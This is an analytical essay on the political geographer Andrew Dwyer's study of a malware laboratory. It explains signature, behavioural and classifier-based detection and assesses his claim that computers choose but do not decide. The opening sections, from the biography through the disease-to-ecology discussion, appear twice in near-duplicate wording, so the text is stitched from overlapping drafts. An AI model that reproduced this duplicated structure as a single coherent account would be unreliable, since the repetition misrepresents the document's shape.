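# Andrew Dwyer on computation, machine learning and agency in security decisions

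## Dwyer's study of a malware laboratory

Andrew Dwyer is a political geographer who studies how people and computers together come to treat a piece of software as dangerous. He received his doctorate from Oxford on 15 November 2019, then held research posts at Bristol (2019–20) and Durham (2020–22), according to Royal Holloway, the University of London college where he lectures in information security. He moved there in autumn 2022, according to Lawfare. Dwyer also leads the UK Offensive Cyber Working Group, a network of academics who study British and international cyber policy, including hacking by states. He appeared in that role before Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025). In 2025 he was also writing a book on computation and geopolitics. It does not seem to have come out, as his biography in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*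 (2026), edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, mentions no book as of July 2026.

Most of this work concerns malware, software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer, and the companies that sell protection against it. Dwyer argues that computers make political choices when they judge software or carry out an attack, though he keeps the word "decision" for people. He developed the argument from seven months inside a commercial malware laboratory, and assessing it requires some idea of what such a laboratory does.

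### How a file comes to count as malicious

Nothing inherent in code marks it as malicious. A routine that encrypts every document on a disk may belong to a backup tool or to an extortionist, and somebody has to work out which. This was slow in the early years of the security industry. Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*, quoted in Carrigan's *the acceleration of viruses and malware* (2015), describes how customers of the security firm Symantec mailed in suspicious files on floppy disks, which might sit in a tray for a week or more before a researcher looked at them. Most of the files turned out to be harmless.

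Analysts still follow the basic procedure they used in the days of the floppy disk. A program reaches a customer as binary, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. The analyst runs it through a disassembler, a tool that turns the binary into assembly code, the lowest level of code that a person can read. The analyst then tries to work out what the program would do, including which files it would open, what it would overwrite and which other machines it would contact. If the program seems harmful enough, the analyst writes a detection, a rule that a computer can check automatically. The company sends the rule to its customers, whose endpoint protection (the software on individual machines once sold as anti-virus) applies it to every file it scans.

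A detection can be a signature, a pattern specific to malware that somebody has already examined. It might be a fingerprint calculated from the whole file or a distinctive sequence of bytes inside it. Signatures are quick to check and rarely match the wrong program. But a fingerprint of the whole file stops matching as soon as an attacker changes a single byte, and some malware changes its own bytes every time it spreads. A signature also can't be written until somebody has a sample of the malware, which may already have infected a victim by then.

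Behavioural detection can catch disguised malware because it examines what a program does rather than what its file looks like. The security product monitors the program on the customer's machine or in an isolated copy of one, and intervenes if it starts, for instance, to encrypt hundreds of documents in a row. A variant compares activity with what is normal for the organisation and raises an alert about anything unusual. Both methods can detect a program only after it starts running, and both can raise false alarms because legitimate software sometimes behaves unusually too.

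A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, and its developers train it on examples. They collect many files already labelled "malicious" or "benign" and describe each one by features a computer can measure, such as its size, the system functions it calls or how random its bytes look. Training adjusts the weight of each feature until malicious files tend to score high and benign files low. The classifier then calculates a score s(x) for a new file x, say between 0 and 1, and the product blocks the file if s(x) is at least the threshold t.

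Everything then hangs on t. Suppose a company's computers hold a million files, of which 100 are malicious, and that at a given threshold the classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging one benign file in a thousand. That sounds excellent. It also means about 1,000 false alarms for 99 true ones, so that fewer than one alarm in ten is right. Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms and lets more malware through. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no value of t gets rid of both errors, and people at the vendor have to settle how many of each their customers will put up with. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is general: malicious files are rare among all the files on a working computer.)

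Dwyer's *Ecological computationality* (2024), a book chapter based on the same fieldwork, points to two reasons for accepting this trade: the drive for faster detection and for protection against "unseen" threats, meaning malware that no analyst has yet examined. The volume of files is another reason, since no staff of analysts could read every new one. A classifier returns a score within moments for a file that nobody has opened, provided that the file resembles earlier malware in the features the developers chose to measure. "Unseen" here means new to the company, and a program unlike anything in the training data may still pass.

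The extent of the industry's move from signatures to machine learning by the late 2010s is less clear than its publicity suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Machine learning and data science lead fight against cyberattacks* (2018) quoted Joe Levy, chief technology officer of the British vendor Sophos, as saying that signatures were gradually giving way as the first line of defence. Levy named "generalized exploit protections" as the replacement, which Sophos was also selling. These block common techniques for breaking into a running program and need not involve machine learning. Signatures still work well against known malware, and products combine the methods. Researchers outside the companies had little data for training models. Sophos (2021) described SOREL-20M, a collection of malicious and benign Windows programs assembled with the firm ReversingLabs, as the first industrial-scale collection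 that researchers could use.

### Seven months at Sophos

Sophos was also where Dwyer did his fieldwork, at the company's headquarters in Oxfordshire. In an ethnography, a researcher spends a long time among a group of people to understand what they do and how they make sense of it. An autoethnography also uses the researcher's own experience as evidence. Dwyer called his version of autoethnography "becoming-analyst". In *Cybersecurity's grammars*, Dwyer (2021) recounts that he sat in the laboratory, read disassembled code, helped analyse and detect malware, and kept a research diary.

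The diary records things that a technical account would leave out, such as the tea, the hum of the machines, the rows of desks, the air-conditioning for the servers, and the separate "safe" networks on which staff could handle live malware. Dwyer also followed the systems for analysing and visualising large amounts of data, and the upkeep of the "engines" that carry detections to customers. When the destructive program NotPetya broke out on 27 June 2017, an analyst whom Dwyer calls Adam (a pseudonym) ran in breathless at about a quarter past two. People shouted across the room while fragments of news arrived over Twitter. "We posted information on a shared page", writes Dwyer, who by then counted himself among the analysts, and a detection soon went out.

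Dwyer's study is good evidence that a verdict on a file comes from a chain of work involving people, tools and networks, which a customer who sees only a warning on the screen has no reason to suspect. The work also gave Dwyer a practitioner's sense of the limits of understanding malware. He reports that even with the code in front of him, it was not always clear how it led to what the malware did. An interviewer who had never read disassembly would have had to rely on someone else's account of this difficulty.

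The study is weak evidence for some claims. One laboratory cannot show how the rest of the industry works, and a diary does not measure how often a classifier errs or how often analysts overrule it. Dwyer learned the trade from its practitioners, so he may also have picked up their assumptions. Readers cannot easily check the diary because he keeps the data from public release for privacy and ethical reasons, though researchers may ask for access. The fieldwork took place in 2017, so its picture of machine learning is nearly a decade old.

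The more important limit seems to be that no amount of time at Sophos could establish that computers make choices. Two observers could watch the same classifier block the same file and disagree about whether it made a choice or performed a calculation, because they hold different views of what choosing is. Dwyer can draw cases from the laboratory, but his argument about choice has to be judged separately.

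### From disease to ecology

Dwyer's doctoral thesis, *Malware ecologies* (2019), starts from the medical language used in computer security. Computers catch "viruses", "infections" spread, and some vendors have sold their products as an "immune system" for the enterprise. Dwyer calls the thinking behind this language a "patho-logic". In his account, it blurs the distinction between living and non-living things, so that computers seem to fall ill as bodies do, and it produces a kind of security that reduces malware to the intentions of whoever wrote it.

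The last step is not obvious, since a biological virus has no author and the comparison with disease might be expected to lead away from intent. One possible link is that if malware is a contagion, it merely carries a harm, and the only questions about it are how to identify and remove it. But somebody wrote it, so whatever is political about the episode must lie with that person, much as the politics of a poisoning lies with the poisoner and not with the arsenic. Technical staff then clean up the infection, investigators look for the culprit, and nobody has much reason to study what the program itself did.

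Others had disliked the disease metaphor before Dwyer. *What if we talked of digital 'weeds' rather than 'viruses'?* (Carrigan, 2015) reproduces a passage from Finn Brunton's book *Spam* about Alan Solomon, a veteran antivirus researcher who found "virus" too emotive and proposed "weeds" instead. His term draws attention to the environment, since weeds do well where everyone grows the same crop and nobody tends it, conditions similar to those of badly maintained computers all running Microsoft Windows. Solomon's complaint is slight evidence against any suggestion that the whole industry accepted the language of disease without question. It also shows that the language had practical consequences, since people who thought of malware as weeds would spend a security budget differently from those who thought of it as a disease.

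The thesis instead proposes an "eco-logical" view. By ecology, Dwyer means the machines, networks, organisations, infrastructure and politics that surround a program and shape what it does. For example, the same worm could have very different effects in two companies. It could stop business within an hour at a company where every computer runs the same unpatched system on a single open network, but disable only one machine at a company whose staff have divided the network into isolated segments. The worm's author had the same intention in both cases, so intention cannot explain the difference. Dwyer goes further and describes malware as political actors "making limited choices" within these surroundings.

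Like the metaphor it replaces, "ecology" is borrowed from biology, but I do not think an objection to the word alone weakens Dwyer's argument much. His ecologies include power supplies and investment decisions, and nothing in them depends on a computer resembling an organism.

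## Dwyer's study of a malware laboratory

Andrew Dwyer is a political geographer who studies how people and computers together come to treat a piece of software as dangerous. Oxford awarded his doctorate on 15 November 2019, and he then held research posts at Bristol (2019–20) and Durham (2020–22), according to Royal Holloway, the University of London college where he lectures in information security. He moved there in autumn 2022, according to Lawfare. He also leads the UK Offensive Cyber Working Group, a network of academics who study British and international cyber policy, including hacking by states. He gave evidence to Parliament on that subject in March 2025 (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *Oral evidence*, 2025). In 2025 he was writing a book on computation and geopolitics, but it does not seem to have come out, since his biography in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*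 (2026), edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, mentions no book as of July 2026.

Much of Dwyer's work concerns malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer) and the companies that sell protection against it. He argues that computers make choices when they judge software or carry out an attack, and that these choices are political, though he keeps the word "decision" for people. He developed this argument from seven months inside a commercial malware laboratory.

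### How a file comes to count as malicious

Nothing inherent in code marks it as malicious. A routine that encrypts every document on a disk may be part of a backup tool or an extortion scheme, and somebody has to work out which. This was slow in the early years of the industry. Carrigan's *the acceleration of viruses and malware* (2015) quotes Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*, which describes how customers of the security firm Symantec mailed in suspicious files on floppy disks. A disk might sit in a tray for a week or more before a researcher looked at it, and most of the files turned out to be harmless.

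Analysts still use the basic procedure from the days of floppy disks. A program reaches a customer as binary, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. The analyst runs it through a disassembler, which turns the binary into assembly code, the lowest level of code that a person can read. From this the analyst tries to work out what the program would do, such as which files it would open or overwrite and which other machines it would contact. If the program seems harmful enough, the analyst writes a detection, a rule that a computer can check automatically. The company sends the rule to its customers, whose endpoint protection (the software on individual machines once sold as anti-virus) applies it to the files it scans.

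A detection can be a signature, a pattern specific to malware that somebody has already examined. It might be a fingerprint calculated from the whole file or a distinctive sequence of bytes inside it. Signatures are quick to check and rarely match the wrong program. But a fingerprint of the whole file stops matching as soon as an attacker changes a single byte, and some malware keeps changing its own code. Analysts also need a sample of the malware before they can write a signature, and by then it may already have infected someone.

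Behavioural detection can catch disguised malware because it examines what a program does rather than what its file looks like. The product monitors the program, either on the customer's machine or in an isolated copy of one, and intervenes if it starts, for instance, to encrypt hundreds of documents in a row. A variant raises an alert when activity departs from a baseline of what is normal for the organisation. Both methods can detect a program only after it starts running, and both can raise false alarms because legitimate software sometimes behaves oddly too.

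A classifier is a program trained on examples to sort items into classes. Its developers collect many files already labelled "malicious" or "benign" and describe each one by features that a computer can measure, such as its size, the system functions it calls or how random its bytes look. Training adjusts the weight of each feature until malicious files tend to score high and benign files low. The classifier then scores each new file, say between 0 and 1, and the security product blocks the file if its score is at or above a set threshold.

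The classifier's errors then depend on the threshold, t. Suppose a company's computers hold a million files, of which 100 are malicious, and that at a given threshold the classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging one benign file in a thousand. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms along with 99 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is right. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more malware through. As long as the scores of malicious and benign files overlap, no value of t eliminates both kinds of error, and people at the vendor have to decide how many of each their customers will tolerate.

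Dwyer's *Ecological computationality* (2024), a book chapter that draws on the same fieldwork, links the acceptance of this trade to the drive for faster detection and for protection against "unseen" threats, meaning malware that no analyst has yet examined. Volume is another reason, since no team of analysts could read every new file. A classifier can score a file within moments, before anyone has opened it, but it may miss malware that differs from its training examples in the features the developers chose to measure.

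By the late 2010s, the industry's move from signatures to machine learning was less clear than its publicity suggested. In SiliconANGLE's *Machine learning and data science lead fight against cyberattacks* (2018), Joe Levy, chief technology officer of the British vendor Sophos, said that signatures were gradually giving way as the first line of defence. But the replacement he named, which Sophos also sold, was "generalized exploit protections". These block common techniques for breaking into a running program and need not involve machine learning. Signatures still work well against known malware, and products combine them with other methods. Researchers outside the companies had little data to train models on. Sophos (2021) described SOREL-20M, a collection of malicious and benign Windows programs that it had released with the firm ReversingLabs, as the first industrial-scale collection that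 researchers could use.

### Seven months at Sophos

Sophos was also where Dwyer did his fieldwork, at the company's headquarters in Oxfordshire. An ethnographer spends a long time among a group of people to understand what they do and how they make sense of it, and in an autoethnography the researcher's own experience becomes part of the evidence. Dwyer called his autoethnography "becoming-analyst", a fairly literal name. In *Cybersecurity's grammars*, Dwyer (2021) describes reading disassembled code and taking part in the analysis and detection of malware, which he recorded in a research diary.

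The diary records details that a technical account would leave out, such as the tea and the hum of the machines. The laboratory Dwyer describes includes air-conditioning for the servers, separate "safe" networks, systems for analysing large amounts of data, and the upkeep of the "engines" that carry detections to customers. When the destructive program NotPetya broke out on 27 June 2017, an analyst whom Dwyer calls Adam (the names are pseudonyms) ran in breathless at about a quarter past two. People shouted across the room while fragments of news arrived over Twitter. Dwyer counts himself among the analysts when he writes, "We posted information on a shared page". A detection soon went out.

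The study is good evidence that a verdict on a file comes from a chain of work involving people, tools and networks. A customer who sees only a warning on the screen has no reason to suspect this. The study also gives Dwyer a practitioner's sense of the limits of understanding malware. Dwyer reports that even inside the laboratory, it was not always clear how what malware writers had written led to what the malware did. An interviewer who had never read disassembly would have had to rely on someone else's account of this.

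Dwyer's study is weak evidence for some claims. It covers one laboratory, so it cannot establish how the rest of the industry works, and a diary does not measure how often a classifier errs or how often analysts overrule it. A researcher who learns a trade by taking part in it may also pick up the practitioners' assumptions. Readers cannot easily check the diary because Dwyer withholds the data from public release for privacy and ethical reasons, though researchers may ask for access. Dwyer's observations of machine learning there date from 2017, so they are nearly a decade old.

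A different and seemingly more important limit is that no amount of fieldwork at Sophos could establish that computers make choices. Two observers could watch the same classifier block the same file and disagree about whether to call it a choice or a calculation, because they disagree about what choosing is. The laboratory gives Dwyer cases to think with, but the argument about choice has to be judged separately.

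### From disease to ecology

Dwyer's doctoral thesis, *Malware ecologies* (2019), criticises the security industry's habit of thinking about malware in biological terms. The industry speaks of "viruses" and "infections", and some vendors have sold their products as an "immune system" for the enterprise. Dwyer calls the thinking behind this language a "patho-logic", a pun on pathology. He argues that it blurs the distinction between living and non-living things, which makes analogies between biology and computation easy to draw, and that it produces a kind of security that reduces malware to the intentions of whoever wrote it.

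The last step is not obvious, because a biological virus has no author and the comparison with disease might be expected to lead away from intent. Perhaps the link is that a contagion only carries a harm, so if malware is one, there is nothing to ask about it beyond how to identify and remove it. But somebody wrote the malware, so on this view whatever is political about the episode must lie with that person, much as the politics of a poisoning lies with the poisoner and not with the arsenic. Technical staff clean up, investigators pursue the culprit, and nobody has much reason to study what the program itself did.

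Others had disliked the disease metaphor before Dwyer. Carrigan's *what if we talked of digital ‘weeds’ rather than ‘viruses’?* (2015) reproduces a passage from Finn Brunton's book *Spam* about Alan Solomon, a veteran antivirus researcher who found "virus" too emotive and proposed "weeds". The word "weeds" draws attention to the conditions that let them spread. Weeds do well where everyone grows the same crop and few people tend it, and Brunton saw the same weakness in a world of poorly patched computers all running Microsoft Windows. Solomon's complaint is weak evidence against any suggestion that the whole industry accepted the language of disease. It also suggests why the language matters in practice, since people who think of malware as weeds would spend a security budget differently from people who think of it as a disease.

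Dwyer instead proposes an "eco-logical" view. For him, an ecology includes the machines, networks, organisations, infrastructure and politics in which a program runs and which shape what it does. The same worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, might get into two companies. In one, every computer runs the same unpatched system on a single open network, and the worm stops the business within an hour. In the other, staff have divided the network into isolated sections, and the worm disables only one machine. The worm's author had the same intention in both cases, so intention cannot explain the difference.

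Like the metaphor it replaces, "ecology" comes from biology, but this is a minor problem for Dwyer, because his ecologies include power supplies and investment decisions, and nothing in them depends on a computer resembling an organism. His description of malware as political actors "making limited choices" in their ecologies is harder to defend. The example of the two companies supports his account of ecologies, but it doesn't show that malware is a political actor, since surroundings also determine how far a fire spreads and nobody concludes that fire is one.

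Dwyer develops the view through four cases: Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from 2008; Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges; the Dukes, a family of espionage tools that researchers link to Russian intelligence; and the 2017 outbreaks of WannaCry and NotPetya, which he treats as one case.

### Whose security

Dwyer also presents the thesis as a contribution to critical security research, which had seldom studied malware. The field is critical in that its scholars question the assumption that security is simply a good that experts supply. They ask whom a measure protects, whom it harms, and who had the authority to call something a threat.

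In *What Can a Critical Cybersecurity Do?*, Dwyer, Stevens and colleagues (2022) put these questions to their own field. The six authors, whose disciplines range from international relations to computer science and creative practice, wrote the article as a conversation. They worked entirely online during the pandemic and kept some of their marginal comments as footnotes. They object to research that treats the state as a closed unit, or that designs for an abstract "user" who often turns out to be a rational, privileged and able-bodied man. They grant that such work has its uses but argue that it loses sight of actual people and communities.

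Dwyer begins his opening statement by noting that he is a white man in a field that has favoured white men from its earliest days. He argues that better representation would not be enough, because it also matters who has the power to change things and to shape ideas of what cybersecurity is. He proposes a cybersecurity of "pluriverses", a term he takes from Arturo Escobar for the idea that many worlds and ways of knowing exist side by side. This would mean listening to people of the global majority about how and why they are insecure before exporting European or American technology to them. Dwyer names no system or policy that would fit this description, and his objections are clearer than his proposal. Lizzie Coles-Kemp's reply in the same article is more concrete. She describes an industry that has grown up around "correcting" people on the theory that humans are the weakest link, and notes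 that even contrary messages from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have had little effect.

The questions readily apply to a malware laboratory. A jealous partner might, for example, install an application on someone's phone to follow their movements (the example is not Dwyer's). The application does what its maker advertises, and the partner may own the phone. Whether a security product flags it depends on whether the vendor means to protect the phone's owner or the person carrying it, and analysts cannot determine that by disassembling the application. If the vendor's developers label the application "benign" in their training data, the classifier will tend to give similar programs a low score.

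Coles-Kemp's reply also bears on Dwyer's own work. Academic cybersecurity, she writes, draws its power from its links with industry and government, and those links tie scholars to the arrangements they mean to criticise. Dwyer did his fieldwork inside a vendor. MacColl and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 volume, for which he wrote part of the conclusion, received funding from the National Cyber Force, which conducts Britain's offensive cyber operations. These links don't show that his conclusions are wrong, and he could not have studied the laboratory without the vendor's access. Dwyer acknowledged the difficulty in 2022, writing that scholars must be able to speak to the world of policy, if only to secure funding, even while they try to take its institutions apart.

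## Why computers choose but do not decide

Anyone who says that a classifier chose to block a file needs an account of what choosing is. Dwyer takes most of his from N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar who writes about computing, and adds a definition of politics. In *Cybersecurity's grammars*, Dwyer runs the steps together over a few paragraphs, but they can be separated:

1. Anything that reads signs, interprets them and selects a response is a "cognizer".
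2. Computers do this. Rocks and ocean waves do not.
3. To select a response in this way is to make a choice.
4. Politics is the capacity to read, interpret and act on signs.
5. So computers are political actors.

Dwyer also limits the agency he attributes to computers by arguing that they choose but do not decide. In his view, decisions are reflective and socially informed, while computers only calculate.

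### Reading signs

In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) treats a sign as something present that points to something absent. For example, when temperatures drop in autumn, a deciduous tree withdraws sap from its branches and its leaves fall. The cold is a sign of the winter that has yet to arrive. The tree has no concept of winter, but cold has reliably preceded winter throughout the history of the species, so Hayles counts the withdrawal of sap as an interpretation. She takes this approach from biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, and extends it to machines.

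Interpretation also requires at least two options, since otherwise there is only a chain of causes. A rock on a slope has no options, but a program with the instruction "if A, do B; if C, do D" has two, and what it does depends on what it reads. Dwyer's example is malware that reads the machine it has reached and, following its authors' instructions, infects it or leaves it alone. Hayles adds that a computer may have both a program that can detect when a virus has infected it and information about how to "cure itself". Dwyer objects to the language of disease and would presumably describe this differently.

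Biosemioticians have mostly refused to count computers as cognitive. Hayles quotes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who says software amounts to human intentions for configuring a machine, and Wendy Wheeler, who notes that a computer without a program is an inert collection of materials. Hayles replies that both assume a thing must be autonomous to be cognitive. That holds for organisms, which have to keep themselves alive, but not obviously for machines that people design for a purpose. I think this reply works, but if computers are cognitive only in partnership with people, their choices are not wholly their own. Dwyer seems content with that, since in *Ecological computationality* he writes of "shared" processes of choice-making.

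The objection that a computer manipulates signs without knowing what they stand for is harder to answer. Hayles asks instead what information the computer has about its own workings and surroundings, and she locates the meaning of an action in its consequences. In *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson 2018), a dialogue with the media theorist Tony Sampson, she credits this view of meaning to the philosopher John Dewey. She also corrects herself there for implying that a computer knows it has a purpose, and substitutes "design mandates". On her account, a detector interprets a sequence of bytes if the sequence leads it to block a file that it would otherwise have allowed. Few people would deny that computers interpret in this sense, but it is weaker than the ordinary sense, so less follows from it.

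### What makes a choice political

The thinness matters because Dwyer defines politics as "a capacity to read, interpret, and act on signs". This nearly repeats the definition of a cognizer, so anyone who accepts that computers are cognizers has no grounds left to deny that they are political. People who doubt that malware is political usually think that politics involves something more, such as power or conflicting interests. Dwyer leaves these out of his definition without arguing for the omission.

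The definition is also too broad. Dwyer lists plants among the cognizers, so by this definition a tree that drops its leaves is a political actor. Some scholars of the "more-than-human", who count non-humans among the participants in political life, might accept that. But NotPetya would then be political only in the way that a tree is, and the claim about malware would lose most of its interest.

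Dwyer had earlier treated the matter as more open. While a researcher at Bristol, he gave a talk called *Deciding on Choice* at King's College London, and in his summary he lists "what makes something 'political'" among the things people have to decide. *Cybersecurity's grammars* also contains the start of a better definition. Dwyer uses "grammar" for what results when authors' instructions, computation and its surroundings act together, and he writes that grammars produce unequal arrangements of "who and what counts".

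A selection could be called political when it settles a matter over which people's interests conflict. This definition would cover whether a security product flags a tracking app installed by a jealous partner, but not when an oak drops its leaves. It would give Dwyer a reason to call a classifier's verdict political that doesn't depend on how he defines cognition.

*What is Digital Ecologies?*, by Searle, Giraud and colleagues, cites Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's argument that every category favours some point of view and silences another. That alone doesn't make the classifier an actor. Bowker and Star had spreadsheets and filing cabinets in mind as well as computers, and a filing cabinet's categories can be political even though the cabinet chooses nothing. To show that a computer is a political actor, Dwyer must also show that it contributes something to the selection that the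 people who built it had not already settled. How much it contributes depends on the system.

### Recognition and recursivity

Machine learning is Dwyer's best case for computation making a large contribution. In the abstract of *Ecological computationality*, he writes of computation's capacity for "(re)cognition", a pun on recognising and thinking again. A trained detector recognises a new file as malicious by its resemblance to files already labelled. Its classifications therefore depend on earlier judgements, and can in turn inform later ones. Dwyer calls this feeding of earlier results back into later operation recursivity.

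Recursivity matters to the argument because, as Hayles explains, a computer's basic circuits are deterministic, so a flexible program needs some source of contingency. She names two sources, randomness and recursivity. In a system that learns, outputs return as inputs, and the system sets how much weight they carry in the next cycle. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that began with only the rules of the board game Go and played against itself. It played like a beginner after three hours, but after 70 hours it could beat its predecessor, AlphaGo, by 100 games to none, using strategies that nobody had written into it.

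A malware detector may have a slower feedback loop that runs through its vendor. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 files that all use the same packing tool, which compresses a program and obscures its code. Ninety are malware and ten are legitimate products from small software firms. If the vendor adds all 100 to its training data as "malicious" without reviewing them, the next version learns from data in which the tool looks like a stronger sign of malware than it is. That version blocks more of the small firms' products, although nobody at the vendor has concluded that they are dangerous, and those verdicts may also become training data.

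Dwyer's chapter appeared in *Digital ecologies*, a collection edited by Turnbull, Searle and colleagues. Most of the other contributors study how technology comes between people and living things, such as livestreamed chickens and satellite-tagged birds, whereas Dwyer treats the software itself as a non-human participant. According to Searle and colleagues, his vignettes from the malware laboratory trace layers of code that refer back to one another, and show how the resulting agency disrupts software engineers' work. Disruption alone is weak evidence of choice, since a frayed cable also disrupts engineers. It is stronger evidence if the engineers are surprised by how the system selects among responses, as they would be with the packing tool.

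Dwyer claims that more choices become possible as developers build software on top of software and feed large amounts of data to machine-learning algorithms. This is more convincing if "more choices" means more occasions on which the software's authors have not settled the outcome in advance, rather than more options on each occasion. A signature and a classifier may have the same two options, to block a file or allow it. But an analyst who writes a fingerprint for one file knows what it will match, whereas the developers of a classifier cannot list the files it will block and have to run it to find out.

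Some classifiers leave even less to their developers, who no longer specify which properties of a file should matter. In *Malware Bytes*, Holt and Raff (2024) describe a decade of work at the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, an American government research centre. Their group built models that learn from the raw sequence of bytes in a file, whereas most earlier methods extracted features from each file first. The group found these models surprisingly effective.

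Dwyer's reference to "unsupervised" algorithms, which look for patterns in unlabelled data, fits malware detection poorly. A classifier trained on files labelled "malicious" or "benign" depends on those labels, and analysts supplied many of them. Its recursive loop therefore carries forward people's judgements along with the machine's outputs.

### Why a choice is not a decision

In a blog post, *Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* (2020), Dwyer disputes the familiar claim that algorithms and AI make decisions on our behalf. He argues that computation "can never make a decision". In his view, computation makes choices that are political and that condition decisions, but decision is distinctly human.

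A year later, Dwyer explained that a decision is one "high-level, reflexive, and abstracted form of choice", so most choices are not decisions. People also choose without deciding, as when someone snatches a hand away from a hot pan without reflecting on it, and Dwyer accepts that they make many choices before they are aware of them. Computers, however, only ever choose, because they select by calculation and not through an understanding informed by social life. Following the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, he calls their way of recognising the world "alien". It may work, but it doesn't follow the conventions that people negotiate with one another.

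Hayles uses "decision" more broadly than Dwyer does. In her dialogue with Sampson, she writes that a computational system "makes a decision" when it follows an if/else instruction, and that single-celled organisms make decisions too. So Dwyer can rely on her account to show that computers choose, but he has to defend his narrower use of "decision" himself.

The restriction has some practical appeal because Dwyer's vocabulary leaves room for both the people at the vendor who set the threshold and what training and feedback added to the algorithm. Customers may forget those people when a company says its algorithm decided to block a program, and may overlook the training and feedback when the company calls the algorithm a mere tool. The easiest way to see whether Dwyer draws the line in the right place is to try it on particular systems, from very simple to quite capable. The test that follows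 is not Dwyer's.

### Four systems

An old thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit and starts the heating. A digital one has a sensor and a line of code that turns on the heating if the temperature is below 19 degrees. Dwyer classes non-computational technologies as noncognizers, so of the two, only the digital thermostat could choose. But Hayles's criteria don't separate them. The metal strip has two possible responses, and the temperature determines which one occurs, as it does with the tree. Neither the strip nor a computer has a stake in survival, but Hayles holds that design and purpose take the place of survival for machines, and people designed the strip for a purpose.

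Dwyer concedes that at the level of electronic circuitry, choices are "barely distinguishable from the material proposition expressed in its hardware ...". By "proposition" he means what authors build into code or hardware, which sets the range of what a computer may do. An AND gate, for example, outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and its wiring fully determines this response. Dwyer says that such circuitry alone would be a noncognizer, and that choices arise when many such materials work together. Hayles similarly finds interpretation only at the level of whole programs, where complicated logic processes unpredictable inputs.

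The concession is sensible, but it blurs the contrast with rocks and waves. Determinism cannot disqualify the gate, because a program made of gates is also deterministic and does the same thing whenever its state and inputs are the same. Handling unpredictable inputs cannot be the criterion either, since every thermostat responds to changes in the weather. That leaves complexity, which comes in degrees. A simple digital thermostat seems to be at the edge of Dwyer's category or just outside it, and he does not specify where the edge is. This does little to weaken his claims about malware, which is far more complicated. But "cognizer" covers a range, so showing that something is a cognizer establishes little unless we also know where in the range it falls.

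In a signature match, a product checks a file against the fingerprint of known malware. It reads a sign and selects one of two responses, so it makes a choice in Dwyer's sense. Very little of that choice belongs to the computer, because an analyst has already judged the file and the product only establishes that it is the same one. A signature for a short sequence of bytes leaves the computer slightly more to choose, because it can match files that no analyst has seen. Dwyer's phrase in *Malware ecologies*, "limited choices", fits both cases.

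Dwyer's distinction best fits a trained classifier. The vendor's staff chose the labels and the threshold, but nobody settled the answer for a new file in advance, and the verdict depends on weights that nobody wrote. If people's interests conflict over the file, the verdict is also political in the fuller sense suggested above. Yet it would be odd to call the verdict a decision, because the classifier can't question whether "malicious" is the right word for a tracking application or consider an employee's explanation for a strange program on her laptop.

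People can both choose and decide, and in practice they often do. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues write that files are judged by a combination of fixed rules, machine-learning classifiers and, more importantly, human experts. In Dwyer's terms, the rules and classifiers make choices that inform the experts' decisions.

Suppose that in 2026 a company passes its security alerts to an agent built on a language model, trained on an enormous amount of human writing and able to use software tools. One alert shows that an accountant's laptop copied hundreds of client files at three in the morning. The agent searches the logs and at first treats the copying as likely theft. It then finds from a calendar that the accountant is in Singapore, reads the company's backup policy, and finds a message in which she told the IT department that she was going to copy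 the files. It revises its assessment and closes the alert with a paragraph of reasons.

The agent is calculative throughout. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, given all the text so far, or p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The system selects a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This is a simple form of recursivity, since each output becomes part of the next input. But the agent also took account of a workplace policy and a message between colleagues, and it revised its first view. By any ordinary standard its conclusion was socially informed, and it involved at least something like reflection.

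Dwyer (2021) describes choices as "calculative rather than socially informed", treating the two as alternatives. The agent suggests that a system could be both, because "calculative" describes how it works and "socially informed" describes what it takes into account. If so, showing that computers calculate does not establish that they can never decide.

Dwyer could also defend the line between choosing and deciding by appealing to the "embodied, affectual mode" of recognising the world that he contrasts with calculation. The agent has no body and, one might say, does not dread missing a real theft or facing an accountant it has wrongly accused. But Dwyer would need to explain why decision requires embodiment and feeling. He could argue instead that the reasons the agent gives may not match the process that produced its verdict. That may be so, but people's explanations of their own choices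 are often unreliable too, and Dwyer himself describes human decision as "always partial and multiple".

A more promising defence is that whoever decides something becomes answerable for it. Colleagues can demand that an analyst justify closing the alert, and she may lose their trust or her job if she was careless. The agent can produce a justification, but it has nothing comparable to lose. Perhaps that is part of what Dwyer means by "socially informed", though he doesn't spell it out. The claim that computers don't decide would then be about their standing among people, and better models alone would not overturn it. But standing depends on institutions, which can change. The law already treats companies as able to make decisions and answer for them, though they are not people in the everyday sense. So this defence supports the claim that computers do not decide now much better than the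 claim that they never will.

### When decisions become hybrid

Dwyer's later research statement, on his Royal Holloway profile, may seem to give up his 2020 claim that decision is distinctly human. It describes a project on how practitioners, researchers and policymakers understand the role of decision when security relies on machine learning, and on how decisions "become hybrid along with computational forms of recursivity". It is not obvious how decisions could become hybrid if they are distinctly human.

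The word can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, a person still makes the decision, but computational choices have shaped her options and evidence. This fits the 2020 post, where Dwyer already held that algorithmic choices condition decision. On the stronger reading, the person and the machine make the decision together. This is compatible with the statement that computation can never make a decision, since computation would not be making it alone, but it is hard to reconcile with calling decision distinctly human.

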